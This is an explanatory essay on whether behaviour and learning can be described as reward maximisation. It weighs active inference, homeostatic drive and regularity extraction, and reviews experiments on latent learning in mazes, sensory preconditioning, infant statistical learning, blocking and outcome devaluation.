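The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of rational choice and guarantee that some utility scale fits the preferences. The fifth allows the learner to collect that utility as rewards, one step at a time.

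Some plausible goals fail the test. Suppose an animal wants as much food as possible, provided that its average safety score doesn't fall below 0. Gamble A brings an average of 0.5 units of food at a safety of 0. Trip B brings 1 unit at a safety of −1, which is too low, so the animal prefers A. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the animal goes out or stays in its burrow, where it gets no food and has a safety of 1. With the coin flip, A averages 0.25 units of food and a safety of 0.5, while B averages 0.5 units and a safety of 0. Both now meet the safety limit and B brings more food, so the animal prefers B. This reversal violates independence, so no single reward can express the goal. Bowling and colleagues give these payoffs in abstract form to show how a limit on one quantity can prevent a learner's goals from being reduced to one number.

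The proof shows that a suitable reward exists, not that any brain receives it. If the reward may depend on the learner's whole history, the first four conditions are enough to guarantee one, because the reward can be whatever the latest event added to the utility. But a squirrel would need a complete memory of its life to compute that reward.

Value depends on assumptions in a similar way. Fox and Loewenstein argue that even REINFORCE needs value to learn, and they trace that need to the objective. Assuming that an animal maximises its expected, discounted total reward already defines a value for each action. To drop value, a researcher would have to question whether animals are indifferent to risk, discount the future at a constant rate and know what situation they are in. If these assumptions fail, value in the classical sense may not exist. A learner could still improve by judging how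 well a whole episode went, so some form of evaluation would remain.

### Preferences as expectations

The neuroscientist Karl Friston starts from prediction. In his theory, active inference, an organism has a model of how hidden states of the world cause its sensations, and the model includes expectations about which sensations it will have. Preferred outcomes are among those expectations. When sensation and expectation disagree, the organism can revise its beliefs or act to change what it senses. Either way it reduces a quantity called free energy:

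F = −ln p(o) + D[q(s) ‖ p(s|o)]

Here o is what the organism observes, s is the hidden state of the world that caused the observation, and q(s) is the organism's belief about that state. The first term is surprise, which is large when the organism's model gave the observation a low probability. The second term measures how far the organism's belief is from the best belief its model allows, given the observation. The second term is never negative, so free energy, the sum of the two, is never less than surprise. Perception reduces the second term by improving the belief, and action reduces the first by bringing about a less surprising observation.

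Suppose a rat's model gives a probability of 0.73 to water on the tongue and 0.27 to a dry tongue. The surprise is then 0.31 for water and 1.31 for dryness, so the rat drinks. The theory needs no separate reward, but the expectation of water must persist even when experience contradicts it. If the rat revised it like other beliefs, a long drought would teach the rat to expect a dry tongue, and it would stop looking for water. Friston's account therefore relies on evolution to build in some expectations that an animal's own experience doesn't overturn.

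The best-known objection is the dark-room problem. If organisms minimise surprise, they should find a dark, silent room and stay there, because nothing in it would surprise them, yet animals forage, play and explore. Friston, with Christopher Thornton and Andy Clark, replied that surprise depends on the organism's model. An animal that expects food, warmth and company would be increasingly surprised by its hunger and isolation, so it would leave.

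The reply makes the theory consistent, but the explanation now depends on what the animal expects. The animal leaves because it expects to be fed, much as a reward theorist would say it leaves because food is rewarding. If the animal stayed in the room, a theorist could say it expected darkness. The reply therefore explains foraging only if researchers can learn what an animal expects without first watching what it does.

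### What a redescription predicts

To turn rewards into expectations, we raise e (about 2.72) to the power of each reward and scale the results so that they add up to 1. With a reward of 1 for water and 0 for no water, this gives 0.73 and 0.27, the rat's expectations above. The surprise of water is exactly 1 lower than the surprise of no water, so a rat that minimises expected surprise ranks every gamble over water in the same order as a rat that maximises reward. The same calculation in reverse turns expectations into rewards. So far, neither theory has absorbed the other, because they describe the same choices in different notation.

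In the RL Debate Series, a set of talks and discussions in 2025–26 at the Redwood Center for Theoretical Neuroscience in Berkeley, Eli Sennesh described the reward function as an existence proof, according to Sensorimotor AI's account. If an animal acts coherently, some function describes its behaviour, but this doesn't show how to find that function or how a brain implements it. The moderator, Hadi Vafaii, suggested that all the speakers' theories minimise some prediction error. Sennesh answered that this was true but empty, because any stable system can be written as moving downhill on some function. A marble settling at the bottom of a bowl fits that description. If a rat turns left, a theorist can assign left turns a high reward or a high expected probability, but could have done the same for right turns if it had turned right, so neither kind of description predicts by itself which way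 the rat will turn.

Each theory becomes testable when its defenders specify it before the experiment. A reward theorist has to define the reward, such as millilitres of water for a thirsty rat, keep that definition in new situations, and name a learning rule. If the rule is temporal-difference learning, for example, the theory predicts blocking, so it would be wrong if a cue added to one that already predicts the reward gained value.

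An active-inference theorist has to say what the animal expects, which expectations experience can change, and how the animal chooses an action. In one common version, the animal scores each action by its expected surprise minus the information it expects to gain about hidden states, then chooses the action with the lowest score. Suppose one spout always gives water. A second gives water 73% of the time, and whether it does depends on a hidden setting of the box, which the result reveals. The first spout scores 0.31. The second scores 0 because its expected surprise and expected information gain are both 0.58. The animal should try the second spout, while an animal that maximised water alone would choose the first.

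An experimenter could offer rats that choice, but theorists on both sides could adjust their accounts to fit the result. The active-inference theorist could assume a stronger expectation of water, which would make the uncertain spout less attractive. The reward theorist could add a reward for information, and Sutton suggested to Patel that an animal's reward should include a component for understanding its environment better. With those adjustments, the theories would again predict the same choices. To learn anything from the test, researchers would have to fix the strength of both preferences in advance, for example from a separate experiment.

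The strong regularity thesis has the same problem. The claim that reward learning is regularity extraction, with food as one of the events, is compatible with almost any result unless its proponents add that animals learn about food and neutral events by the same rule. Ferrari and colleagues point to evidence against a shared rule. When animals learn about reward, a cue that already predicts it typically blocks learning about a new cue presented alongside it. In some studies of incidental learning without reward, the predictive cue instead improved learning about the new one. If this contrast holds up, a single rule based on prediction error can't explain both results without further assumptions. The evidence would be stronger if the same subjects showed both effects with the same cues, because the studies also differed in what subjects were doing.

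Sennesh's own remedy, according to Sensorimotor AI, is to use quantities with physical units. He suggested that the basal ganglia estimate an animal's net energy gain per unit of time during foraging. Vafaii said this looked like the value function Sennesh wanted to abolish, and Sennesh readily agreed. He objects to a theory whose central quantity no experimenter could measure, not to the idea that the brain evaluates its progress. Adam Lowet, who defended reinforcement learning, replied that value functions were still useful because they explain how animals learn as well as what they choose.

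### Reward as relief of a bodily need

One way to fix the reward in advance is to derive it from the body. Yoshida, Sprekeler and Gutkin (2025), in *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning*, review a theory that Mehdi Keramati and Boris Gutkin developed from Clark Hull's idea of drive. The body has a set point for each need, such as water, salt or temperature. Drive, d, measures how far the body is from all its set points:

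d = (Σ|h* − h|ᵐ)^(1/n)

where h is the present level of each need, h* is its set point, and m and n are adjustable numbers that shape the curve. The reward for an event is the amount by which it reduces drive.

If m = 4 and n = 2, a rat that is 3 units short of water and has no other need has a drive of 9. Drinking one unit leaves it 2 units short and lowers its drive to 4, so the reward is 5. The same drink gives a reward of only 1 if the rat starts 1 unit short, and −1 if it is already at its set point. The formula explains why water is worth more to a thirsty animal, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning whoever sets up the model has to specify this difference.

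It also makes less obvious predictions. If the rat is also 3 units short of food, one unit of water reduces drive from about 12.7 to 9.8, for a reward of 2.9 instead of 5. Hunger should therefore make water less rewarding, and Yoshida and colleagues cite behavioural studies that found this kind of competition between needs. The rat should also avoid risk. If it needs only water, one certain unit gives a reward of 5, while an even chance of two units or none gives an average reward of 4.

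Yoshida and colleagues prove that maximising this reward is the same as minimising the body's deviation from its set points over time, as long as later rewards count for less. Without that discount, every route back to the set point would earn the same total, 9 for the thirsty rat, however long it stayed thirsty. With the discount, an animal can also gain by acting before a need arises. In a simulation by Keramati and Gutkin, a bell came before a drop in temperature, and the simulated animal learned to shiver at the bell. Shivering made it slightly too warm for a moment but less cold afterwards.

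Here reward maximisation and the regulation of bodily states are equivalent. The equivalence is useful because physiologists can measure water balance and temperature separately from behaviour, but it covers only part of what animals do. A fed rat that explores an empty maze, for example, doesn't reduce its hunger or thirst. Yoshida and colleagues suggest adding internal rewards for novelty or prediction errors, but that again raises the question of who decides what counts as rewarding.

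### Whether reward could train perception

Another argument against a single description is that different brain regions seem to need different teaching signals. Astral Codex Ten's *Motivated Reasoning As Mis-applied Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of someone who visits lion country. If a lion mauls them, their brain should become less likely to produce plans like that one. But suppose they see the lion in time and run away frightened. Recognising the lion was unpleasant, so if their visual cortex learned from pleasure and pain as planning does, it would learn not to recognise lions, and the next lion would eat them. The post concludes that some brain regions are basically behavioural and learn from reward, while others are basically concerned with what is true and do not learn from reward.

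This argument works well against a visual system that learns from the feeling that immediately follows each act of recognition, but less well against one that learns from long-run reward. Suppose a fright carries a penalty of 1, and an unnoticed lion attacks one time in ten, with a penalty of 100. Failing to see a lion then carries an average penalty of 10, so a learner that could estimate that average would keep seeing lions. But to estimate it, the learner would have to survive attacks by lions it hadn't noticed and trace its injuries back to a failure of vision. It couldn't learn from a fatal attack, though natural selection can act on such deaths across many animals.

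Reward also carries too little information to train vision efficiently. An animal can learn from a single number that something went wrong, but not whether it misread an edge, a colour or a distance. It can check all of those at once against the next moment's image. This simpler point could therefore replace most of the lion argument, and it also applies to nuts and other things that an animal is pleased to see.

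Neither point contradicts Silver and colleagues, because perception can help an animal get reward even if it isn't learned from reward. Silver and colleagues note that how dangerous it is to mistake a crocodile for a log depends on whether an animal is walking or swimming, and that turning the head to check for a predator takes energy and time. Reward could well teach an animal where to look and how carefully. Astral Codex Ten describes the same complication: turning towards a yellowish blob is an action, but one taken to gather information. People who dread bad news about their taxes may learn not to open the budgeting program, even though they can't train themselves to believe that the taxes are done. The post offers this as speculation about why people believe comfortable falsehoods. It suggests that many activities involve both learning from reward and learning from input, so the two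 can't be separated simply by brain region.

### Dividing the work

If different kinds of learning need different signals, the brain may use several kinds. Kenji Doya, a computational neuroscientist, proposed in 1999 that the cortex specialises in unsupervised learning, the basal ganglia in learning from reward, and the cerebellum, a large structure at the back of the brain, in supervised learning, which corrects an output by comparing it with a target. This seems to conflict with Sutton's claim that supervised learning doesn't occur in animals. But the cerebellum's error signals can come from the movement itself, as when an image slips across the eye because the eye turned too slowly. Since this correction needs no teacher, the cerebellum may use the mathematics of supervised learning, as Doya proposed, even if Sutton is right that animals don't have a teacher giving them the correct output.

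Doya divided the brain by type of learning. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who studies brain-like artificial intelligence, instead separates the parts that learn from the parts that steer the learning. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone has also argued that evolution gave the brain built-in signals that direct what it learns. In Byrnes's version, the cortex builds a model of the world mainly by predicting its input, while the hypothalamus and brainstem contain mostly innate circuits. When a rat first tastes sugar, one copy of the taste signal goes to the cortex, which learns what sugar is like and where it was. Another goes to the brainstem, which triggers salivation and other innate reactions. Other circuits learn to predict those reactions from the cortex's model. Later, thinking of the place brings a prediction of sugar, and the innate circuits reward the thought if the rat is hungry but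 not if it is sick.

On this account, regularity extraction supplies most of the knowledge, and innate signals determine which parts of it matter. The strong regularity thesis faced the problem of explaining how knowing that the left turn leads to food makes a rat turn left. On this account, an innate response to food, which is not itself a regularity, makes the rat act on that knowledge. To test the account, researchers would have to identify the innate circuits and show that they change little with experience. The account also gives only a sketch of how a predicted reaction leads to a detailed plan.

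Ferrari and colleagues propose two kinds of learning that interact. Statistical learning can supply the map an animal uses to plan, and reward affects which parts of the world the animal explores, so the map may leave out anything that doesn't matter for the task. In a task with two categories of objects, for instance, someone learning for reward may pick up only the feature that separates the categories, while someone learning the statistics may learn what the members of each category are generally like. Ferrari and colleagues therefore expect the two kinds of learning to produce different knowledge from the same sensory experience. This claim is more useful than the observation that both are present, because an experimenter can test it by giving two groups the same objects, rewarding only one group, and then testing both on features the task didn't require.

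### Estimates from the RL Debate Series

In the last session of the Berkeley series, Vafaii asked the six speakers how much of biological behaviour standard reinforcement learning explains. Sensorimotor AI reports these answers:

| Speaker | Estimate | Reason or qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Lowet | 10–20% | The basal ganglia take up about 1.5% of human brain volume, and reward maximisation describes perception, walking and language poorly |
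| Eli Sennesh | 10% | Reward functions don't identify anything an experimenter can measure |
| Fritz Sommer | 10% | No separate derivation reported |
| Tom Ringstrom | 20–30% | It has no chance of explaining how someone decides to move to a new city and start a new career |
| Anne Collins | 10–20% | The term covers different things in engineering, psychology and neuroscience |
| Niels Leadholm | 20% | It lacks structured representations and unsupervised learning from movement and sensation |

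These figures are opinions and weren't calculated from data. The speakers didn't agree on a unit, so one may have been counting kinds of behaviour and another hours of the day. Lowet's argument from volume is the most concrete, but a small structure can influence much of what an animal does, and reward signals also reach parts of the brain outside the basal ganglia. The question also covered only standard reinforcement learning, which is much narrower than the claim by Silver and colleagues that every ability serves some reward. Still, Lowet gave a low figure even though he was there to defend the theory.

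The speakers' reasons are more informative than their percentages. Sennesh argued that laboratory tasks hide the behaviour that reinforcement learning explains least well. A monkey trained to look left or right for juice is given its goal, and if it pursues a different one, experimenters tend to dismiss that as misbehaviour. If he is right, the success of reward models in such tasks is weak evidence that they explain behaviour elsewhere. Lowet agreed that this was a problem, but said no one had yet devised an animal experiment that could address it. Collins doubted that there was a single principle to find, because evolution builds brains by adding to what already exists, under tight limits on resources.

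## Experiments on learning without reward

Since the 1920s, experimenters have tested whether learning requires reward by exposing animals or people to some regularity without reward, then checking whether they learned it. An animal may learn something but have no reason to act on it, so many of these experiments add a reward or punishment at the end.

### Latent learning in mazes

In 1929, Hugh Blodgett introduced the term "latent learning" for learning that does not yet show in an animal's behavior. He sent three groups of hungry rats through a maze with six choice points once a day. One group found food at the end from the first day, another from the third, and the last from the seventh. The two later groups kept making many errors until they found food, but soon afterwards they made about as few as the group that had found food from the start.

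Tolman and Honzik ran rats through a maze with 14 choice points, and one group never found food in it. These rats kept making more errors than the others, so practice alone doesn't explain why the group first fed on day 11 improved so suddenly. Ormrod (2008) points out that the day-11 group even overtook the rats fed from the start.

Ormrod notes that both unfed groups also improved somewhat before any food appeared. Hull's followers could argue from this that some reward had been present all along. A rat that reached the end box got out of the maze and went back to its home cage, where it was fed. Backing out of a dead end freed it from a confined space, and being handled or exploring new corridors may have been pleasant.

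Philip Jensen's *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning* (1957) describes Kenneth MacCorquodale and Paul Meehl's version, which also explains the sudden drop in errors. In Hull's theory, the tendency to respond is habit strength multiplied by drive. Suppose that after the unfed runs, habit strength is 0.3 for the correct turn and 0.2 for the dead end. With a drive of 1, the two tendencies differ by only 0.1. Once the rat has found food, the sight of the maze arouses an extra drive for food. If that raises the total drive to 3, the difference grows to 0.3 and the rat makes far fewer errors, although neither habit strength has changed.

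Blodgett's design makes this hard to rule out because, as Philip Jensen explains, rats with fewer unfed runs also differ in handling, hunger and general familiarity with mazes. A better design lets one group explore the test maze freely while a control group spends the same time in a different maze. Donald Thistlethwaite's 1951 review listed 76 references and sorted the experiments into four types. Jensen judged that Blodgett's design and free exploration mostly gave the same result, with rats that knew the maze making fewer errors.

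The results of the other two types were highly contradictory. In one, rats that had eaten and drunk their fill passed food or water in a maze and later had to find it when hungry or thirsty. In the other, hungry rats passed water, or thirsty rats passed food, before the experimenters switched the rats' need. Both types tested whether a rat notices where something is when it doesn't currently want it. The mixed results leave open the possibility that a rat's needs affect what it learns about a maze.

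Philip Jensen ran three experiments with 77 rats. In the first, 21 rats either explored a maze with dead ends for six hours over two days or stayed in a smaller maze. The explorers then did better than the others over 16 trials with food. Jensen had fed all the rats in the small maze beforehand, so this result is hard to reconcile with MacCorquodale and Meehl's account, which requires that the rats have not previously encountered food in a similar place.

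In the second experiment, rats explored only the correct path, with the dead ends blocked off, and gained no advantage. In the third, the maze had many possible routes and no dead ends, and exploring again gave no advantage. Philip Jensen concluded that rats merely learn to avoid dead ends, because repeatedly being shut in one makes it less attractive, and that they don't form a map. The third result is only weak evidence against a map. Knowing the layout saves a rat less effort when there are no dead ends, so a small benefit would be easy to miss.

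Experiments that vary where exploration ends test more directly whether leaving the maze is the hidden reward. *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations* (Menezes, Zeng and Cheng, 2026) describes a study by Karn and Munn with five groups of rats. One group explored for five days, and each trial ended when the rat reached the empty place where food would later appear. Another group explored for the same length of time, but the experimenters removed each rat from wherever it was. Exploration that ended at the future food place helped most, as expected if removal is rewarding. But the rats removed from arbitrary places still learned faster than rats that had not explored, and a reward for leaving the maze could hardly have taught them the way to the food.

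Menezes and colleagues explain the difference with the successor representation, which stores the places a learner expects to visit given its past behaviour. In their simulations, a learner whose unrewarded trials ended at the future goal later learned faster than one that had wandered or had practised reaching the wrong place. The successor representation could therefore produce the difference without any reward during exploration. However, the learner also replayed staying at the goal, to imitate confinement in a goal box, and this may account for part of the advantage.

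Exposure can also slow later learning. *Human latent inhibition* describes how early maze studies found that exposure could either speed up or slow down later learning, which led researchers to test exposure to a single stimulus. An animal that has repeatedly heard a sound with no consequence is slow to learn that the sound now predicts something. The animal has learned during the exposure, but the effect on later learning is the opposite of the one in Tolman's maze. An experimenter who measured only whether exposure helped could therefore wrongly conclude that the animal had learned nothing.

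Textbooks often present the evidence as simpler than it is. In *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, Robert Jensen (2006) reviewed 48 introductory psychology textbooks and criticised the claims that behavioural theories could not explain latent learning and that it unequivocally proved reinforcement unnecessary. The maze experiments show that rats can learn a useful amount without finding food, but they are weaker evidence that nothing else rewarded the rats.

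### Mice in a labyrinth

In 2021, Matthew Rosenberg, Tony Zhang, Pietro Perona and Markus Meister published a study of mice in a labyrinth whose corridors forked repeatedly, leading to 64 end points. For one night, in darkness, each of 20 mice could move freely between its home cage and the maze. Half were thirsty and could get water from a port at one end point. The others had free access to water at home and received no reward in the maze.

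After about ten drinks, the thirsty mice could run to the water by routes that required ten correct choices between two corridors. A mouse choosing at random would get ten such choices right about once in a thousand attempts. Rosenberg and colleagues estimated that the mice learned about a thousand times as fast as mice do in standard laboratory tasks, where they choose repeatedly between two responses. Many mice improved abruptly from one minute to the next. From early in the night, mice ran straight back to the entrance from deep in the maze, although they had wandered on the way in.

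Ferrari and colleagues cite the study as an example of structure that animals learn by exploring and later use to find water. The study supports that reading, because ten rewards are very few for learning such long routes by strengthening one turn at a time. But the thirsty mice had access to water from the first minute, so the experiment, unlike Blodgett's, did not separate unrewarded exploration from rewarded learning. The study also doesn't show that mice consult a full map when they explore. Simple rules about which way to turn next largely explained their search, without requiring the mice to remember everywhere they had been.

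### Sensory preconditioning

Mazes make it hard to remove every possible reward, because the animal is always going somewhere. In 1939, Wilfred Brogden used a simpler procedure with dogs, now called sensory preconditioning. He presented a sound and a light together 200 times, with no consequence. He then followed one of them with a shock to the paw until the dog lifted its leg whenever that cue appeared. When he finally presented the other cue, which had never come before a shock, the dogs often lifted the leg, but dogs that had not experienced the sound and light together rarely did.

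A comparison with dogs that had never heard or seen the cues can't rule out that familiarity with both cues makes a dog respond to either one, even if it has learned nothing about their relationship. Later experimenters therefore gave control animals the same number of sounds and lights, but at separate times. These animals responded less than those that received the sounds and lights together, so the pairing matters.

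In 1972, Ross Rizley and Robert Rescorla tested how the response reaches the untrained cue. After training rats to fear one cue of a pair, they repeatedly presented that cue without the shock until the fear faded. Fear of the other cue faded too, as expected if the rat connects the second cue to the shock through the first. They also tested second-order conditioning, in which a cue comes to evoke fear after being paired with one that already does. Fear of this second cue largely survived the same procedure. The cue had been paired with something frightening, so it could have acquired a fear response of its own.

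Temporal-difference learning stores nothing when two neutral cues occur together, so it can't explain sensory preconditioning by itself. Even if the animal associates the sound with the shock only in the second stage, because the light reminds it of the sound, it must have learned that the light and sound go together before either cue had a consequence. The brain's reward circuitry can still be involved, since dopamine activity helps such links form in rats.

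Sawa, Leising and Blaisdell (2005) describe higher-order conditioning of this kind as a possible mechanism for building cognitive maps from separate associations. But people don't always combine what they have learned. In *Retrospective linking in visual statistical learning*, participants saw pairs of images, including a pair that connected two earlier pairs. Afterwards they recognised the pairs they had seen, but they did not perform significantly better than chance when they had to link the outer images through the connecting pair. Participants who had been told to learn the associations could make the link. Exposure alone may therefore not be enough for people to combine separate associations.

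### Syllables and shapes

Jenny Saffran, Richard Aslin and Elissa Newport asked in 1996 whether 8-month-old infants could find words in speech from statistics alone. They made up four three-syllable words, such as "tupiro" and "golabu", and a speech synthesiser repeated them in random order for two minutes. The speech had no pauses or changes of stress to mark where words began. Within a word, the same syllable always followed a given syllable, so the transition probability was 1. At the end of a word, any of the other three words could follow, so the probability was about 0.33.

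The researchers played one string of syllables repeatedly until the infant looked away from a blinking light. In the first experiment, 24 infants listened to words for 7.97 seconds on average and to the same syllables in a new order for 8.85 seconds. The second experiment was harder because it compared words with strings that crossed a word boundary, which the infants had also heard, but less often. Another 24 infants listened to the words for 6.77 seconds and the boundary strings for 7.60 seconds. The words for some infants were the less familiar strings for others, so a preference for certain sounds can't explain the difference.

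The differences are group averages of under a second. They show that infants told the strings apart, but not that the infants treated any string as a word with a meaning. They also don't show that infants learned transition probabilities, because the words occurred about three times as often as the boundary strings. In 1998, the same three researchers made some words more common than others, so that boundary strings from the common words occurred as often as the rare words. Infants still told the two apart, which a count of whole strings can't explain.

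Regularity learning also occurs in vision. In 2002, Natasha Kirkham, Jonathan Slemmer and Scott Johnson showed infants aged 2, 5 and 8 months a series of coloured shapes in which certain shapes always followed others. When the researchers then alternated this series with a random one made from the same shapes, infants of all three ages looked longer at the random series.

None of these infants had a task or received a reward for learning, but they may still have been paying attention. In 1997, Saffran and colleagues played a stream of made-up words to adults and children who were drawing on a computer and had not been told to listen. After 21 minutes, both groups recognised the words better than chance. In 2005, however, Nicholas Turk-Browne, Justin Jungé and Brian Scholl mixed a stream of red shapes with a stream of green ones and gave people a task that involved only one colour. People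 later recognised recurring groups of shapes in the colour they had attended to, but not in the other.

In *Visual statistical learning requires attention*, Duncan, van Moorselaar and Theeuwes (2024) base the conclusion in their title on visual search experiments. Participants looked for a target shape among other shapes without being told about a regularity in the display. If attention is generally needed, people can learn without intending to, but what they learn depends on their current task as well as the input, even when the task doesn't involve learning the regularity. The drawing experiment doesn't contradict this, because drawing may leave people with enough attention to follow some of what they hear.

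### Blocking

In the 1960s, Leon Kamin found a kind of failure to learn that might distinguish reward learning from regularity extraction. He taught rats that a noise came before a shock, then added a light to the noise for several more shocks. When he later presented the light alone, the rats kept pressing a lever for food almost as usual. They scored 0.45 on a scale where 0.5 means no fear and 0 means that pressing stops completely. Rats trained only with the noise and light together scored 0.05, which showed that learning about the noise first had blocked learning about the light.

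The Rescorla-Wagner rule predicts this blocking, because the noise left no prediction error to drive learning about the light. If blocking never occurred with neutral events, the rule could not explain both kinds of learning. But that would not show that regularity extraction works without prediction errors, because a learner that computed a separate error for each cue would also show no blocking.

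In *Forward and backward blocking in statistical learning* (2024), Nazlı, Ferrari and colleagues tested this with pictures of everyday objects. Participants saw two pictures in succession and pressed a key to say whether the second was an electronic object. They were not told that the first picture predicted the second. In 120 trials, picture A preceded X. In the next 240, A and a new picture, B, appeared together before X, while a new pair, C and D, appeared before Y. The researchers then showed A, B or D alone, followed equally often by the expected picture or an unexpected one. A faster response to the expected picture meant the participant had learned the association.

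A second experiment reversed the order of training, so participants first saw A and B together and later saw A alone. In backward blocking, learning more about A weakens what people have already learned about B. Each experiment kept 50 participants.

| Training order | Cue shown alone | Response to expected picture | Response to unexpected picture | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, then A with B | A | 460 ms | 477 ms | 17 ms |
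| A, then A with B | B | 469 ms | 488 ms | 19 ms |
| A, then A with B | D (control) | 481 ms | 489 ms | 8 ms, not reliable |
| A with B, then A | A | 477 ms | 487 ms | 10 ms |
| A with B, then A | B | 496 ms | 496 ms | 0 ms |
| A with B, then A | D (control) | 491 ms | 501 ms | 10 ms |

In the first experiment, people learned more about B than about the control picture, which is the opposite of blocking. In the second, they showed no sign of knowing what B predicted, although they knew what the control predicted. Nazlı and colleagues say the second result supports a similarity between statistical and reinforcement learning, and note that two error-based models can explain it. Ferrari and colleagues, two of whom worked on these experiments, later used the first result to contrast the two kinds of learning but did not discuss the second result.

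The absence of ordinary, forward blocking is better supported than the extra learning about B. In two supplementary experiments, one with 100 participants, Nazlı and colleagues again found no blocking, but they also found no extra learning about B. Schmidt and De Houwer (2019) also found no blocking in two large online studies, in which people responded to colours while irrelevant words or shapes predicted the colours.

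The experiment may have failed to find blocking because people had not learned the first association well. Suppose they had learned A's link to X only to a strength of 0.4 out of 1. Under the Rescorla-Wagner rule, A and B would share the remaining 0.6, so B would reach 0.3, while C and D would share the full amount and reach 0.5 each. The rule still predicts weaker learning about B, but the difference would be hard to detect when full learning changes response times by less than 20 milliseconds. Nazlı and colleagues suggest instead that the new picture attracted attention, which would have increased learning about B and could have hidden any blocking.

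An even larger problem is that the experiments differ in more than reward. People in many blocking experiments are trying to work out what predicts what, and may reason that since A already predicts the outcome, they can't tell whether B does. Nazlı and colleagues cite studies with neutral material in which blocking occurred when people learned intentionally but not when they learned incidentally. This suggests that blocking may depend on intention instead of reward. For now, blocking is poor evidence that the brain has separate rules for reward and for neutral events. To test this, researchers would need to vary reward and intention independently, with associations strong enough for blocking to show.

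### Whether curiosity is a reward

A reward theorist can still say that all these learners were rewarding themselves. New corridors, sounds and pictures might satisfy curiosity, and that satisfaction might strengthen whatever the learner did or noticed. But this explanation is circular if the only evidence for the reward is that learning occurred. Meehl addressed this problem in a 1950 paper on the law of effect by requiring that a reward identified in one situation also strengthen different behaviour in another. Food passes this test, and so does a chance to look around, at least for monkeys. In 1953, Robert Butler reported that monkeys in a closed box learned to choose the correct colour when their only reward was a view through a window.

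Curiosity could therefore explain why a rat enters a new corridor or an infant keeps listening, but it is less able to explain what they learn. Suppose every new syllable gives an infant a little pleasure. The pleasure would encourage the infant to listen, but it would be the same whether "la" or "ti" came after "go", so it couldn't teach the infant to expect "la". A reward for predicting correctly would distinguish the two. But to calculate it, the infant's brain would have to compare the syllable it expected with the one it heard, and that comparison already provides the information needed to improve the prediction. Animals and people can thus learn regularities without external reward, and if an internal reward is involved, it is more likely to influence what they attend to than to supply the content of what they learn.

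Learning something without reward may not always be enough to make an animal act on it. People categorise an expected picture faster, and infants look longer at an unfamiliar string, without any reward for doing so. But knowing the layout of a maze does not immediately affect a rat's route. The layout links every place to every other, but the rat has no reason to go to any particular place until it wants something there.

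## Experiments on reward, habit and goals

In the 1890s, Thorndike shut hungry cats in wooden crates with food just outside. Each crate opened if the cat did one particular thing, such as pulling a loop of string or stepping on a pedal. On its first trial, a cat clawed, bit and squeezed at everything until it released the catch by accident. Its escape times fell over later trials, but gradually and unevenly, so Thorndike doubted that cats ever understood how the catch worked. He concluded that the satisfaction of getting out strengthened the link between the crate and the movement that came just before escape. In this original form of the law of effect, the reward strengthens the link but isn't part of what the cat learns.

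Thorndike at first added a law of exercise to his law of effect, under which repetition alone strengthens a link. He later gave it up as a general principle, partly because people who repeatedly drew lines of a set length with their eyes closed became no more accurate unless someone told them which attempts were right. But the idea has survived, and *The Law of Recency* describes the two laws as the basis of the two main current accounts of how habits form.

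### Controlling an event or only experiencing it

An animal can look as if it is learning from a consequence when it isn't. In 1946, Edwin Guthrie and George Horton photographed cats that escaped from a box by tilting a pole, and each cat's movements looked very similar from trial to trial. In 1979, Moore and Stuttard showed that cats rub against a pole in this way whenever they can see a person, even if the pole opens nothing, so Guthrie and Horton's cats were greeting the experimenter.

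A yoked-control design separates the effect of controlling an event from the effect of experiencing it. Two animals receive the same events at the same moments, but only one controls them, as with the pairs of insect legs. In 1967, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave pairs of dogs identical shocks, which one dog in each pair could end by pressing a panel with its head. They later put each dog in a box where it could escape shock by jumping a barrier. The dogs that had controlled the earlier shocks learned to jump, but most of their partners did not.

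Richard Held and Alan Hein used a similar design without reward or punishment. In each pair of kittens, one walked around inside a striped drum and pulled the other, which sat in a small gondola connected to it by bars. Both saw much the same stripes. Afterwards, the walking kittens put out their paws when an experimenter lowered them towards a surface, and they avoided an apparent drop. The carried kittens did neither.

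These results count against any account in which the animal learns only from external events. They are less damaging to a regularity account that includes the animal's own movements among the events. The walking kitten could learn how the stripes shift when it steps forward, whereas its partner had no such relation to learn. But an animal can learn regularities of this kind only by acting, not through exposure alone.

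Yoked designs also have a statistical flaw, which Russell Church described in 1964. Suppose that insect legs never learn, and that half of them rise after 5 shocks and the other half after 20. The shocks stop for both legs as soon as the controlling leg rises, so the controlling leg always gets enough. Its partner gets too few if it needs 20 and the controlling leg needs only 5, which happens in a quarter of pairs. The controlling legs therefore end up higher on average, even without learning.

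Experimenters can avoid this problem by rewarding different animals for opposite movements. In 1932, G. C. Grindley sounded a buzzer to guinea pigs and gave some of them carrot for turning their heads left and others for turning right. Each group came to turn in the direction that was rewarded. The pairing of buzzer and carrot can't explain the difference, because it was the same for both groups.

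Some actions don't change in response to their consequences, even when the animal badly needs a different result. In an experiment reported in 1986, Wayne Hershberger gave chicks a food bowl that retreated at twice their speed when they ran towards it and followed them at twice their speed when they ran away. The chicks had learned to connect the bowl with food, and they kept running towards it regardless of the result.

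### Making the reward worthless

If a rat presses a lever more often because pressing brings food, it has learned from a consequence, but it may not know what the consequence is. Under Thorndike's rule, it needs only a link between the lever and the movement. In 1981, Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson tested whether rats know more than that. Their rats earned one kind of food by pressing and received another kind free. The experimenters then made the rats dislike one of the foods by following it with an injection that causes nausea. When the rats could next press the lever, those that disliked the earned food pressed less than those that disliked the free food. Both groups had been sick, so general illness or caution couldn't explain the difference. The rats must have known which food came from pressing.

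*Accelerated habit formation following amphetamine exposure* describes a typical recent version, which has four steps:

1. Rats learn to press a lever for food.
2. On each of three days, the rats receive 40 free portions of that food. Immediately afterwards one group gets an injection of lithium chloride, which makes them ill, and the other gets harmless salt water.
3. A day after the last injection, the rats can press the lever for ten minutes, but no food arrives.
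4. On the following day, pressing produces food again for 15 minutes.

Step 3 leaves out the food because a rat that got it could learn directly that pressing now leads to something nasty, which would weaken an ordinary stored link or value. Without the food, a rat can press less only by combining two things it learned on separate occasions, that pressing brings the food and that the food is now bad. Step 4 checks whether the rats had turned against the food, which the experimenter needs to know if they kept pressing in step 3.

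Rats usually press less in step 3 after moderate training, but often don't after extended training. In 1982, Adams reported that devaluation reduced pressing after 100 rewarded presses but not after 500. The overtrained rats kept working for food they would refuse to eat, so their pressing had become what researchers call a habit, meaning it no longer depended on the food's value to them.

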